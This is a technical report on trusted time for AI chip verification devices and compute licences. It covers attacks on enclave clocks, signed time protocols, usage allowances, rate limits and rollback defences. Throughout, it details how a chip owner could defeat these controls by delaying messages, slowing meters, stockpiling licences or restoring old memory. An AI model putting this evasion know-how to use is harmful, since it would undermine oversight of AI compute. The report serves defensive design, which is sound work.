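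The experiment lasted only minutes, but a clock that gained 113 milliseconds a second for a week would end up 19 hours fast. At that rate, a device with a weekly limit would release almost six extra allowances a year, as would every other device that followed the same clock.

Some of this happened without an attacker. The clocks typically drifted by about 110 parts per million, over five times the usual drift of ordinary quartz, because Triad measured its counter's speed over such short periods. The nodes still followed whichever clock was fastest, and in one run their time jumped by 50 to 70 milliseconds.

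### TriHaRd stops the error from spreading

The group released a redesign in December 2025, ahead of a 2026 conference. *TriHaRd* (Bettinger, Ben Mokhtar and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the attacker controls at most f of the cluster's 2f + 1 nodes, so a cluster of three can tolerate one malicious node and a cluster of five can tolerate two.

The main change is that nodes compare clocks but never adopt one another's time. After an interruption, a node sends its time to the others and needs f of them to agree. The agreement has to be mutual, because an attacker who delays replies could make a slow clock look right to its own node. A node that can't get enough agreement stops supplying the time, which keeps a fast clock's error from spreading.

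TriHaRd also closes other gaps that the attack on Triad had exposed:

- A node measures its counter's speed over about 100 seconds, so a delay of 100 milliseconds would distort the result by roughly 0.1 per cent instead of ten.
- If 1.5 seconds pass without an interruption, the node treats its time as doubtful anyway and checks it again. An owner gains little by keeping interruptions rare.
- If the counter jumps by more than 100 microseconds during an interruption, the node raises an alarm.
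- Each node also has to stay close to the time authority. With an allowed drift of 15 microseconds a second and a check every 64 seconds, the tolerance is 960 microseconds.

The tests used three nodes, and in the attack tests one of them was malicious. In the slow-clock attack, the attacker delayed messages on Triad, as before, but on TriHaRd it ran the clock slightly slow and pushed the counter forward just before each check.

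| Test | Triad | TriHaRd |
|---|---|---|
| One machine, no attack | Drifts by hundreds of microseconds a second or more | Stays within 50 microseconds |
| Separate machines, no attack | Errors from tens of milliseconds to seconds | Stays within one millisecond |
| Share of time available, no attack | 99.8 to 99.9 per cent | About 99.98 to 99.995 per cent |
| Slow-clock attack | Attacked node loses 93 milliseconds a second | Attacked node stays within 130 microseconds |
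| Fast-clock attack | Clocks gain hundreds of milliseconds a second or more | Attacked node stops supplying the time |

The slow-clock attack on TriHaRd cut the attacked node's availability, the share of time during which it could tell the time, to 60 per cent, while the honest nodes stayed at 99.98 per cent. The attacker could slow the clock further by making several small jumps, but this reduced availability even more.

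All the attack tests ran on a single machine. The group also ran TriHaRd on four rented cloud machines, three for the nodes and one for the authority, but only without an attack. In the attack on TriHaRd, code placed inside the enclave produced the false counter jumps, rather than an operating system interfering from outside. Bettinger and colleagues say the two methods take about the same time, so the availability figures should be representative.

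TriHaRd has to assume that SGX is intact, the time authority is honest, and the attacker controls only a minority of the nodes. Like Triad, it also assumes that the attacker wants the clock to stay available, but a prover might not. If a verification device blocks the AI chip whenever it can't confirm the time, a prover whose clock is available 60 per cent of the time gives up 40 per cent of its computing to gain a fraction of a millisecond. If the device lets the chip keep running, the prover loses nothing by disabling the clock.

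### Does a trusted clock expose the rest of the enclave?

Nasrullah and Anwar raise a different objection. TimeSeal and T3E supply trusted time only to programs inside the protected area, so any program that needs the time has to move in. Some of those programs may come from untrusted sources and could threaten the sensitive code and data already there, so a better clock could make the whole system less secure. This criticism carries some weight because Anwar helped design TimeSeal. Nasrullah and Anwar also note that neither system includes a secure way to synchronise with outside time.

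They instead propose a new hardware counter that runs at a fixed rate, which every program can read and no software can overwrite. A separate processor would handle synchronisation and store its corrections in registers that untrusted software cannot change. Their earlier design, described in Nasrullah and Anwar's *Trusted Timing Services with TIMEGUARD*, used the protected memory and interrupts of existing trusted execution environments to supply time to ordinary applications.

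TriHaRd offers a partial answer, although Bettinger and colleagues don't present it as one. Its enclave also supplies the time to programs outside, in about 7 to 28 microseconds, so those programs don't need to run inside it. However, the time passes through the owner's operating system, which could alter or delay it.

Newer processors partly provide the hardware that Nasrullah and Anwar want. Intel's TDX and AMD's SEV-SNP protect an entire virtual computer, including its operating system, and also protect its counter from the hypervisor. Bettinger and colleagues still prefer enclaves, because a whole virtual computer is larger and harder to audit.

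The objection matters less for a verification device. It would run a small set of programs that both sides had inspected, and the program that enforces the limit has to be in the trusted base anyway.

### What carries over to verification devices

None of these papers deals with AI agreements, so what follows is inference. A verification device with its own processor would avoid one of the problems, because the prover's operating system couldn't pause it. But a power cut would have much the same effect as a pause.

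The attack on Triad's calibration can also be prevented. Triad calculated its counter's speed from messages that crossed the attacker's network. A verification device could instead store a speed measured at the factory and reject any outside correction of more than one per cent. That margin would be ample for quartz, and it would have blocked both attacks, which changed the assumed speed by about ten per cent.

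The condition on the number of honest nodes is harder to meet. TriHaRd works with one malicious node in three because the other two are honest, but a prover that houses three verification devices may control the surroundings of all three. Compromising two would be enough to defeat the comparison between nodes, because each node needs only one other to agree with it, and two slow clocks could confirm each other. The check against the time authority would remain, but Bettinger and colleagues acknowledge that a slow clock can pass it if the attacker moves the counter forward at the right moments. Adding more devices in the same building wouldn't help, because the prover could tamper with them all in the same way.

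At least some of the clocks therefore have to be out of the prover's reach, for example in the verifier's country or with a neutral third party. Most of the tasks can tolerate the error that distance adds. TriHaRd's nodes had to agree to within half a millisecond in the tests on separate machines, which suits nearby machines in a data centre, but a weekly limit can tolerate an error of an hour or more. However, every message from the remote clocks would reach the device through a network that the prover controls.

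## What can a signed time message from outside prove?

A signed time message is a statement of the current time, signed by an outside party and tied to the device's nonce. In the simplest version the verifier signs it, and the device has stored the verifier's public key since it left the factory. The exchange has four steps:

1. The device generates a nonce and sends it to the verifier.
2. The verifier reads its own clock, which shows the time T, and signs the nonce and T together.
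3. The device checks the signature and checks that the nonce is the one it sent.
4. The device accepts T only if it is later than the last value it accepted. It then stores T in memory that keeps its contents without power.

Both messages cross the prover's network. The prover can't alter T without invalidating the signature, and it can't reuse an old reply, because the old reply contains a different nonce. But it can hold either message back for as long as it likes.

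The rule in step 4 prevents the date from going backwards, but it also makes the verifier's mistakes hard to correct. If the verifier signed a date in 2036 by mistake, the device would reject every correct message for the next ten years. An agreement would need a repair method that the prover could not also use to turn the date back.

### Limits on the true time

The limits in this part follow from the four steps and are not published findings. They assume that the verifier's clock is right.

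When the message arrives, the true time is at least T, because the message did not exist before then. This holds however long the prover has delayed the message, and it would hold without a nonce. The nonce also proves that everything the device did before generating it happened before T.

The nonce also stops the prover from stockpiling signed messages. Without it, the prover could collect one message a day for a month and then deliver them at the same rate, so the device would always be a month behind. A device that uses nonces and sends one request at a time makes its second request only after the first reply arrives, so if the prover holds the first reply for a week, the second will show a date at least a week later than the first.

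There is still no upper limit. A message signed at noon on 3 March could arrive in June, and a device that can't measure elapsed time would have no way to tell. To get an upper limit, the device needs a timer that measures the round-trip time d, from sending the nonce to receiving the reply. The verifier must have signed T during that interval, so no more than d can have passed since:

T ≤ true time on receipt ≤ T + d

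If the timer can run slow by up to a fraction e, the actual elapsed time for a reading of d could be as much as d / (1 − e).

| What the device has | Earliest true time on receipt | Latest true time on receipt |
|---|---|---|
| A signed T and no timer | T | No limit |
| A nonce and an exact timer | T | T + d |
| A nonce and a timer with a known error e | T | T + d / (1 − e) |
| A nonce and a timer that the prover can slow at will | T | No limit |

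The device can keep counting after the message arrives, but the range of possible times widens as it counts. *Roughtime* (Ladd and Dansarie, 2026), a draft Internet protocol for signed time, describes this range as growing at both ends in proportion to the time since the last measurement.

Suppose the timer may run up to one per cent fast or slow. The verifier signs T = 12:00:00 on 3 March, and the timer measures a round trip of two seconds. On receipt, the true time is between 12:00:00 and about 12:00:02. Once the timer has counted a further week, the true time is between 10:20 and 13:42 on 10 March. Another exchange would narrow the range to a few seconds again.

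If the prover holds the reply for six hours, a sound timer reads about six hours, and a device with a limit of, say, ten seconds can reject the reply. But if the prover has slowed the timer to one three-thousandth of its normal speed, it reads only 7.2 seconds. The device then accepts the reply and puts the time at just after noon when it is actually six in the evening.

A slowdown that large is easy to detect by comparing the timer with a second oscillator. Even if an on-chip oscillator ran 15 per cent slow, a ten-second limit would last only 11.8 seconds. The timer only has to work for a few seconds at a time, whereas a calendar clock has to run for months and survive power cuts. The device should keep the nonce in memory that loses its contents when the power goes off. Otherwise the prover could send the request, cut the power for a week, and deliver the reply after a restart.

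### Why a signature does not stop a delay

The signature on a time message stays valid however late the message arrives, even though the time inside it is then out of date. An expiry time in the message would not help, because the device would need to know the current time to apply it. Encryption would not help either, because a prover that owns the cable can delay messages it can't read. According to Nasrullah and Anwar, if an attacker delays the transfer of time, the receiver's clock is wrong by the length of the delay, which can be arbitrarily long.

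Ordinary time protocols are more exposed than the limits above suggest, because they try to give a precise time instead of a range. Most computers set their clocks with the Network Time Protocol (NTP). The computer records when it sends a request (T₁) and when it receives the reply (T₄). The server records when the request arrives (T₂) and when the reply leaves (T₃). The computer then estimates how far its clock is behind:

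offset = ((T₂ − T₁) + (T₃ − T₄)) / 2

This is correct only if the request and the reply take equally long. As Bettinger and colleagues point out, an attacker who delays the request makes the computer's clock seem slow, and one who delays the reply makes it seem fast.

A delayed reply can therefore cancel out a real error. For example, a device whose clock is an hour behind sends a request at noon, when its clock shows 11:00, and the server replies at once. The prover holds the reply until 14:00, when the device's clock shows 13:00. The formula gives (1 hour − 1 hour) / 2 = 0, so the device makes no correction. With a ten-second limit on the round trip, the prover could hide an error of at most about five seconds this way.

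*Encryption is Futile* (2018), a paper on delay attacks against encrypted time traffic, concludes that synchronisation over a network can be highly precise or secure against delay, but not both. It also finds that a receiver can calculate guaranteed bounds on its own clock error. Weekly rate limits and three-month licences don't need high precision.

### Conditions for secure synchronisation

Narula and Humphreys (2017), in *Requirements for Secure Clock Synchronization*, set out what a protocol needs to resist delay attacks. A station with the correct time, the master, sends a signal to a station that wants the time. The second station replies after a short agreed pause, and the master measures the round trip. The system has an alert limit L, the largest clock error it may have without raising an alarm. Narula and Humphreys prove that three conditions are necessary:

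- **Unpredictable signals.** Nobody else can produce either station's signal in advance. In practice, both need a signature or a similar code that depends on a secret key.
- **No faster route.** An attacker can't make either signal arrive earlier by more than L.
- **A known round trip.** The master knows how long the round trip should take and can measure it, both to within L. This includes delays inside the two stations.

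If the signals are predictable or a shorter route exists, an attacker can make one signal arrive early and delay the other by the same amount. The round trip then takes the expected time although the clock is wrong. If the expected round-trip time is uncertain by more than L, the attacker can delay just one signal, because the master can't distinguish the added delay from ordinary variation.

Narula and Humphreys also prove that stricter versions of the conditions are sufficient. The proof assumes an attacker who has limited computing power, can't send signals faster than light, and acts on the channel between the stations. A prover can also interfere with the device itself, which the proof doesn't cover.

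A prover that controls the network could violate some of these conditions. It can't forge the signals unless it extracts a secret key, but it can create a faster route by sending normal traffic on a detour. Suppose each message usually takes 100 milliseconds. The prover could send one through a direct link in 20 milliseconds and make the other take 180. The round trip would still take 200 milliseconds, but the device's clock would be wrong by 80. The prover could also add delay while the verifier is measuring the normal round trip, so that the verifier overestimates it.

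These tricks matter if L is a millisecond, but not if it is ten seconds. A normal round trip takes well under a second, so no shortcut can save ten seconds, and the verifier knows the expected round-trip time accurately enough without measuring it. For the coarse timing that rate limits, licences and most log dates need, a prover that controls only the network cannot violate any of the three conditions. It can still block the messages, or delay them until the device or the verifier rejects the exchange. Location checks need much finer timing, so these tricks could matter there.

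In Narula and Humphreys' arrangement, the master measures the round trip, so a slow timer in the prover's building can't distort the result. A verification device could use the same idea. The verifier signs T, and the device immediately returns a signed acknowledgement, which arrives two seconds later by the verifier's own clock. The verifier then confirms in a second signed message that T reached the device within two seconds. However, the prover can delay that message too, so the device can establish when T arrived but not how long ago that was.

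### Network Time Security

Network Time Security (NTS) adds authentication to NTP. The device first agrees secret keys with the server over TLS, the protocol that also protects websites, and then exchanges time messages authenticated with those keys. Obleukhov (2026) announced in *NTS* that Meta's public time service now supports NTS, so a device can check that the time came from Meta and that nobody modified it on the way.

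To set up the connection, the device has to check the server's certificate, which is valid only between two dates, so it needs a rough idea of the date before it can ask for the time. ServerNews' *Дата, время, подпись*, a Russian summary of Meta's announcement, points out this circularity and reports that the maximum lifetime of such certificates will fall to 47 days by March 2029. A device whose clock stopped while it was switched off for two months could then reject a valid certificate because the certificate's start date appears to be in the future. If the prover sets the clock back, the device may accept an expired certificate whose secret key has since leaked.

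A verification device could avoid the problem by storing the signer's public key permanently instead of relying on short-lived certificates. Even then, as Ladd and Dansarie note, NTS has no way to check that the server itself behaves correctly. The device and server also share the keys that authenticate messages, so either could have produced a given message, and the device could not prove to anyone else that the server had sent a false time.

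### Roughtime

Roughtime is designed for devices that have no estimate of the current time. The device stores a list of servers and their long-term public keys. It sends a nonce to a server, which returns a signed time, T, and a radius, an estimate of the time's accuracy in whole seconds. If the radius is three seconds and the reply arrives d seconds after the device sent the nonce, the true time on receipt is between T − 3 and T + d + 3.

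Each server signs its replies with a temporary key. A certificate signed with the server's long-term key authorises the temporary key for a set period. The device checks that the time in the reply falls within that period, and it doesn't need a clock to do so because the server supplies both the time and the period. But someone who steals a temporary key can keep signing false times from its authorised period, even after that period has ended. For this reason, Ladd and Dansarie say devices should consult at least three servers run by different parties.

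The device queries the servers in sequence and links the replies by hashing the whole previous reply with a fresh random number to make each new nonce. Each reply must therefore be later than the previous one, and anyone who has the messages can verify the order.

Suppose server A gives 12:00:00 and server B then gives 11:50:00, both with a radius of three seconds. The earliest time A's reply allows is 11:59:57, but the latest time B's reply allows is 11:50:03, even though B signed after A. The two signed replies prove that at least one server is wrong but not which one, so the device needs other servers for comparison.

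The device goes through the list twice in the same order. If A's clock is ten minutes slow and A answers first, its early time is consistent with B's later one. The error becomes visible only in the second round, when A answers after B but gives an earlier time.

This check exposes a server that signs a wrong time, but not a prover who delays correct replies. If the prover holds server A's reply for an hour before the device contacts server B, B's time will be an hour later and the replies will still be in order. Roughtime therefore also limits the time between request and reply, although Ladd and Dansarie leave the maximum to the implementer. The device has to measure that interval, so it needs a reliable short-term timer, though not a calendar clock.

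Roughtime is not yet a finished standard. The March 2026 draft is intended for "experimental" status, and its designers say they need practical experience with it, including with maintaining the server lists. In July it was still with the editors who prepare documents for publication, according to the minutes of the IETF (2026), the body that develops Internet standards. The minutes also report that different programs implement different draft versions, which makes testing harder. On the working group's mailing list, IETF's *ntp* (2026), the editors announced another time standard in August but had not announced Roughtime by 1 October.

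Its current signature scheme would also not withstand a quantum computer, as Ladd and Dansarie acknowledge. That could matter for devices that rival states expect to keep in service for decades.

### Authenticated satellite time

Navigation satellites broadcast the time to anyone with a receiver, so the device doesn't need to contact a server. But the broadcast can't include a device's nonce, and the receiver can't measure a round trip. Narula and Humphreys prove that every one-way system is vulnerable to delay, even if its signals are signed. If a signal gives a time five seconds behind the device's clock, the receiver can't tell whether an attacker delayed the signal or the clock is five seconds fast.

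They consider defences in which a receiver looks for unusually strong signals, checks the direction they come from, or compares its results with other receivers. But a capable attacker can cancel out the genuine signal, transmit from the same direction, or delay the signals to all the receivers together. A prover has an easier option because it has physical access to the receiver. Nasrullah and Anwar note that someone with access to a GPS receiver can remove the antenna and connect a cheap device that generates false signals.

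Authentication lets a receiver reject some of these false signals. Galileo, the European Union's satellite navigation system, uses a variant of a method called TESLA. The satellite broadcasts a message with a short code computed from a secret key, and publishes the key a little later. The receiver then uses the key to check the code. Anyone can forge a message once the key is public, so the receiver needs a clock that is already roughly right to be sure that the message arrived before the key was published.

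If a device's clock is a month slow, the prover could use keys published a month ago to forge signals from that date, or play back a recording of the real ones. The prover couldn't forge a date in the future, because the satellites have not yet published the keys for it. Authenticated satellite time therefore gives a lower limit on the true time, as a signed message does, but no upper limit.

The table compares the methods. The entries on delay are inferences from how each one works.

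| Method | What it assumes about the receiver's own clock | What limits a delay |
|---|---|---|
| Simple signed exchange | No date needed, but a timer for the upper limit | The timer's reading of the round trip |
| Network Time Security | A roughly correct date, to check the certificate | The timer's reading of the round trip |
| Roughtime | No date needed, but a timer for the upper limit | A maximum time for each reply |
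| Authenticated satellite time | A roughly correct date, to check the codes | Only the receiver's own clock |

### Between messages

Signed time can replace a local calendar clock. A device that has spent a year in a warehouse with a dead battery can recover the date in one exchange if it still has the signer's public key and a timer accurate enough for it to reject late replies. It doesn't need a real-time clock that runs while the power is off or a starting date from the factory.

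But a device cannot use signed time alone to measure how long passes between messages. Suppose two identical devices with no timers receive the same messages and instructions in the same order. The prover delivers the next message to one device after an hour and to the other after a month. Nothing inside either device distinguishes the hour from the month, so no program running on them can detect the difference.

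The device can calculate the length of a gap between messages only after the next one arrives. If the verifier signed one message on 3 March and the next on 10 March, the device can then calculate that a week passed, but during that week it could not distinguish the second day from the sixth. More frequent messages would help only if the prover delivered them. A device without a timer can, however, stop until a new message arrives, so a prover who withholds messages also delays its own computing.

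## Can rate limits and licence expiry work without a trusted local clock?

Licensing schemes for AI chips already have a substitute for expiry dates. A licence can permit a certain amount of computing, called the usage allowance. The chip counts how much it has used and needs a new licence when the allowance runs out.

CNAS (2024), a Washington think tank, proposed linking a chip's operation to a licence key that the manufacturer or a regulator renews periodically. Petrie (2024) turned this idea, known as offline licensing, into a specific design in *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls*.

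### A licence measured in clock cycles

Petrie's example licence grants 10¹⁵ clock cycles to one chip. It contains the number of cycles, the chip's ID, a licence ID and the regulator's signature, but no date. The mechanism runs in firmware, so existing chips could receive it as an update. After checking its firmware at start-up, the chip does the following:

1. It looks in its permanent memory for a licence. The signature and chip ID must be correct, the allowance must be reasonable (not negative, for instance), and the licence ID must be higher than any the chip has used before.
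2. If there is no such licence, it reports an error and refuses to compute.
3. If there is one, it records the licence ID as used and adds the allowance to a meter.
4. The meter counts down as the chip's clock cycles. At zero, the chip halts and returns to step 1.

At 1.7 GHz, a typical speed for an AI chip in a data centre, the example licence lasts

10¹⁵ / (1.7 × 10⁹) ≈ 588,000 seconds, or about 6.8 days

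Slowing the whole chip doesn't give the prover any more computing. At half speed the licence lasts 13.6 days, but it still covers the same number of cycles. If the meter has its own clock signal, however, a prover can halve the meter's speed, leave the arithmetic circuits alone, and get 13.6 days of full-speed computing from one licence.

Large chips have several clocks. Ma, Forzani and colleagues (2026), in *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, simulated an Nvidia A100 and changed the clock speeds of its memory, cache and internal network separately. When the memory clock ran at one-eighth of its normal speed, performance fell by 68 per cent in the phase where a language model generates its output. The same work therefore took about 3.1 times as long, but the memory clock ticked only 39 per cent as many times as usual. A meter that counted those ticks would miss more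 than half of the work. The meter should instead count ticks of the clock that drives the arithmetic circuits, or count the operations themselves.

Petrie suggests that a chip could compare its clocks to detect tampering, but accepts that meter tampering is generally hard to prevent. If a comparison fails, the chip should throw away the rest of its allowance.

### Reuse, power cuts and stockpiles

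A licence without a date stays valid until the chip uses it, so the chip has to record which licences it has used. Ordinary flash memory is a poor place for this record because the owner can rewrite it. Signing the record doesn't solve this, because the owner can save an old signed copy and restore it later.

Petrie prefers eFuses, tiny fuses that a chip can burn but never repair. A chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare. If each licence burns one fuse, 100 fuses would cover about 680 days of computing with the example licence. For 100 fuses to last five years, each licence would have to cover about 18 days.

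The meter itself loses its count when the power goes off, and the rest of the licence is lost with it. This inconveniences honest operators, but it also prevents a prover from gaining computing by cutting the power. In step 3, the chip must record the licence before it grants the cycles. Otherwise, a prover could compute for a while, cut the power before the chip made the record, and use the licence again.

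Petrie also recognises that owners could save up licences and use them after the regulator has stopped issuing new ones. An Nvidia H100 performs at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second at 16-bit precision, so one example licence covers about 5.9 × 10²⁰ operations. By this rough calculation, a training run of 10²⁶ operations would need at least 170,000 licences, or 17 for each of 10,000 chips. A prover that had saved four months' worth of licences could do the entire run after being told to stop.

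To prevent owners from stockpiling licences, Petrie suggests that chips send signed evidence that they have used their earlier licences before the regulator issues more. The regulator could then limit how many unused licences a chip has at any time, but the owner could still keep those few for years. O'Gara and colleagues suggest a real-time clock to make stockpiled licences expire, but the chip would then need a trusted local clock again.

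Petrie designed the scheme for export controls and says physical attacks could defeat it. Scher and Thiergart think firmware licences on current chips are very unlikely to be secure against states, though security cameras and similar measures might help.

### Thousands of small off-switches

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes new hardware instead. Each AI chip would contain thousands of security blocks, small circuits that each control an essential function, such as adding numbers or routing data. An attacker would have to disable most of them without damaging the chip. Petrie estimates that 10,000 blocks would take up about 0.5 per cent of an H100. Ansari calls this the most detailed design for a hardware off-switch, but lists the years needed to develop new hardware as an unresolved constraint.

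Each block generates a nonce and sends it to the authoriser, usually through the chip's owner. The authoriser signs a licence for that nonce, and the block then adds the licensed amount to its usage allowance. The allowance starts at zero whenever the chip powers on and falls by one with each operation. The block stops the circuit when the allowance reaches zero.

This removes several weaknesses of the firmware design:

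- The prover can't collect licences for future use, because it doesn't know which random nonces the block will generate.
- The block needs no permanent record of used licences, because an old licence won't match a new nonce.
- No central meter exists for the prover to slow down. Each block counts the operations it controls, so the prover would have to tamper with thousands of meters.

Petrie's rules set no maximum for the allowance, so a prover could still stockpile it inside the blocks by repeatedly requesting licences while the chip sat idle. The authoriser would see the requests and could refuse them, and a power cut would erase the stockpile, but a maximum built into the hardware would be a more dependable limit.

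Petrie also describes blocks that need no random number generator. They form each nonce from the block's ID and a count of past licences. The count is stored in antifuses, which are connections that the chip can make once and never undo. Daily licences for five years would need about 2,000 antifuses. But a prover could predict these nonces and request several licences in advance. Writing to an antifuse also requires a high voltage from outside the block, and Petrie acknowledges that an attacker might disable it. The count would then stay the same, and an old licence would work again unless the block checked that the write had succeeded.

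Another variant uses no cryptography, and its security does depend on a timer. The authoriser proves its identity by revealing parts of a long secret stored in the block. After five years of monthly licences, an attacker would know half of the secret and would need about 2²⁵ guesses to forge a licence. Petrie adds a delay of one second per guess, so this would take about a year. An attacker who could make the delay run ten times faster would need less than six weeks.

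### Expiry without a calendar

Neither of Petrie's designs ends a licence on a particular date. The rules below for expiry and rate limits combine usage allowances with signed time messages. They were derived for this report and are not published findings.

Suppose a licence should end at midnight on 30 June. The prover delivers a genuine time message an hour earlier and blocks all later ones. Without a timer, the device has no way of noticing midnight. It can, however, limit how much computing it does before it needs another message:

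1. When its allowance reaches zero, the device generates a nonce and requests the time.
2. If the signed time is before the expiry date, the device sets its allowance to N operations.
3. If the signed time is on or after the expiry date, the device stays blocked.

After midnight, every new message carries a time past the expiry date. The prover therefore has at most one allowance of N operations left, either inside the device or in a signed message the prover has held back. It can't run more than N operations after expiry, however long it blocks the network.

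This limit depends on the device waiting until its allowance is zero before it requests the next message. If it sent the request with r operations left, the prover could hold the reply until after midnight and then use N + r operations. Waiting delays an honest operator very little, because a normal exchange takes less than a second.

A chip that performs 10¹⁵ operations a second would use an allowance of 3.6 × 10¹⁸ operations in one hour at full speed. If the prover obtains a message just before the licence ends at midnight, it can compute for another hour at that speed. A local clock that ran one per cent slow would extend a 90-day licence by almost 22 hours. The table shows the effect of larger allowances.

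| Allowance | Messages per chip in 90 days | Most that 10,000 chips can do after expiry | Share of a 10²⁶ training run |
|---|---|---|---|
| One hour | 2,160 | 3.6 × 10²² operations | 0.04 per cent |
| One day | 90 | 8.6 × 10²³ operations | 0.9 per cent |
| One week | 13 | 6.0 × 10²⁴ operations | 6 per cent |

The prover could save its last allowance by leaving the chips switched on but idle, then use the hour in December. The rule limits how much computing takes place after expiry, but not when. For an agreement about large training runs, an hour's computing six months late is probably harmless. But it would breach a rule that all computing must stop by a certain date, and 10,000 chips could run an existing model for that hour.

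*Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes licensing as a "pause button", with a treaty body that sets quotas of operations and decides whether to renew them. A pause would take full effect only once the chips had used up their quotas, which is a reason to keep the quotas small.

Network failures are a reason to give each licence a large allowance. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so operators have time to restore a broken connection or send licences by another route. *Resourced Authority* separates a slow loop, in which an authority issues licences online, from a fast one, in which the chip enforces them offline. No individual use of a model should have to wait for the authority, but an hourly allowance ensures this only while the connection works.

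Software licensing has the same trade-off. Kumar, Panda and Sarangi (2022) found in *SecureLease* that checking a program's protected environment remotely took three to four seconds, too long for programs that run for only a few seconds. Their server therefore distributes licences in advance, taking account of the network and how likely each machine is to crash. They use the same kind of counter for every type of licence and reduce it whenever some condition is met. But for a licence that lasts a month, the condition would have to involve the passage of time, so the counter alone can't replace a clock.

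A verifier that signs the time messages itself could leave out the date and stop replying when the licence ends on 30 June. Dates are useful if a neutral service signs the time for many devices and doesn't know when each licence ends.

### Rate limits from signed times

A rate limit can use the difference between two signed times. Let L be the permitted number of operations per second. When the device accepts a new time T₂ after an earlier time T₁, it receives a credit of

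L × (T₂ − T₁)

The first message only sets the starting time, T₀, and gives no credit. After k further messages, the credits add up to

L × (T₁ − T₀) + L × (T₂ − T₁) + … + L × (Tₖ − Tₖ₋₁) = L × (Tₖ − T₀)

As long as the signer's clock is right, Tₖ can't be later than the true time, so the total credit can't exceed L multiplied by the true time elapsed since the start.

Delaying messages doesn't change this. Suppose the device accepts a message signed on 1 March, and the prover holds the next one, signed on 8 March, until 20 March. When that message arrives, the device gets seven days' credit. It then requests another message, signed on 20 March, and gets 12 more days' credit, for a total of 19 days' credit after 19 days. A fast local clock would have given the prover extra allowances, but here the prover would need a forged signature or a fast signer's clock to get them.

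A limit on the long-run total does not prevent a burst. Suppose the limit is a tenth of the chip's full speed, and the prover leaves the chip idle for 90 days. The stored credit allows nine days at full speed, and credit earned during those days extends this to ten. In ten days, 100,000 chips running at 10¹⁵ operations a second each would perform 8.6 × 10²⁵ operations, close to a 10²⁶ training run. At the limited rate, the same work would have taken 100 days, giving other states much longer to notice.

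The device can reduce bursts by storing no more than a fixed credit, B, and discarding the rest. Network engineers use a similar method, the token bucket, to control traffic. If the device requests a message only when its credit is zero, the most the prover can use in any period of length w is

2B + L × w

One B is the credit already in the device or in a message the prover has held back. The other can come from the first message the device requests during the period, because that message's credit may cover time before the period began. After that, credit grows no faster than L.

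If B is one hour's credit, the prover can use at most 170 hours' credit in any week, instead of 168. The excess is 1.2 per cent, which the verifier can cancel by setting L slightly lower. So a weekly limit doesn't need a trusted local clock, but it does need messages at least once an hour. A device that was offline overnight would lose most of that night's credit.

### Rules that still need a local timer

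Signed times can't control how fast a chip uses its credit between messages, which matters for some rules but not others.

| Rule | What the device needs |
|---|---|
| A limit on average computing over the whole agreement | Signed times |
| A limit on computing in any week | Signed times at least hourly, and a maximum stored credit |
| A maximum speed that applies at every moment | A local timer, or a limit per clock cycle |
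| A maximum rate of data transfer between chips | A local timer |

O'Gara and colleagues suggest using secure meters to check agreed limits on the data sent between chips, which could prevent a user from connecting too many chips for one training run. If the limit were one gigabyte a second and the device released each hour's allowance all at once, a chip could send 3,600 gigabytes in one burst, which would take eight seconds over a link of 450 gigabytes a second. Such bursts would break a rule about transfer speed, but whether they would make a forbidden training run practical depends on how the run divides its work.

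This timer, like the one that rejects late messages, only has to measure short intervals. If the prover sped it up, the signed times would still limit the total for each hour.

The chip's own clock may be enough to limit computing speed. Ma and colleagues tested ways of slowing an AI chip while it runs, including a credit-based limiter. Their methods cut performance by up to 80 per cent when an eighth of the relevant resource remained, and took effect within 5,000 to 80,000 cycles, well under a millisecond. If such a limiter issued one credit every eight cycles, speeding up the chip's clock would speed up the limiter and the computing together. The prover could gain only as much speed as the circuits could tolerate before making errors. However, the methods were tested only in simulation, and Ma and colleagues assume that nobody can alter the hardware on the chip.

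### Memory that the prover can't turn back

All these rules fail if the prover can restore old values in the device's memory. Restoring an old meter value would return an allowance that the chip had already used. The prover could also reset the last accepted time. If it did so on 1 March and chose 1 January, the next message would give 59 days' credit, and the prover could repeat this as often as it liked.

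One defence is permanent memory whose values can't decrease, such as a monotonic counter. Flash memory is too slow to record every operation and wears out with frequent writing. O'Gara and colleagues suggest saving the count at intervals, perhaps hourly, with a capacitor that supplies enough power for a final save when the electricity fails. Another of their options is to round the count up at each start. If the device adds the most it could have used since the last save, the prover loses credit after a sudden power cut. The TPM's Clock instead falls back to an earlier value.

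A device can also avoid the problem by clearing its state when it loses power, as Petrie's security blocks do. It then restarts with no allowance and requests new authorisation. For a rate limit, the first signed time after the restart becomes the new T₀ and gives no credit. Because the device generated the nonce after restarting, this time can't be earlier than any it accepted before, so the prover can't receive credit twice for the same period. An expiry licence can be loaded again after every start, because it allows no computing without a new time message. The device only needs to store its firmware, its settings and the signer's public key permanently.

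The drawback for honest operators is that, after a power failure, every chip in a data centre needs a message before it can work again and loses the credit for the time it was off. The current values also have to stay inside the chip. If they were in ordinary memory outside it, the prover might be able to restore an old copy without cutting the power.

Baker and colleagues describe how a verifier can check that a chip has stayed on. At start-up, the verifier sends the chip an encrypted password, which the chip keeps only in memory that is erased when power is lost. If the chip can return the password later, it has not restarted. They designed the check to protect records of the chip's work, but it would also show whether a meter had run without interruption.

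### How commercial licence keys handle clock rollback

Some customers have long turned back their computers' clocks to extend software licences. Software companies' products show what works in ordinary use, against users much less capable than a state.

Thales sells Sentinel, a system that protects software with licence keys, which can be small hardware devices or software. *How Sentinel LDK Protects Time-based Licenses With V-Clock*, from Thales, describes a virtual clock for keys that have no clock of their own. The licence manager, a program on the customer's computer, reads the computer's time when it starts and then keeps its own count, so changing the computer's clock while the program is running has no effect on the licence.

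At the next start, the licence manager compares the computer's clock with the time it last recorded. If the computer's clock is more than 24 hours behind, the licence manager blocks programs with time-based licences until the clock catches up. The 24-hour allowance lets customers travel between time zones. An honest customer who gets locked out can exchange files with the software company to correct the virtual clock.

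This detects a clock set to before the last recorded time, but not one that has fallen behind the real time. A customer could switch the computer off for a month, then set its clock to just after the last recorded time, and almost none of that month would count towards the licence's expiry. For software keys, Thales stores the licence information on the customer's own hard drive, so its protection also depends on preventing the customer from restoring an old copy.

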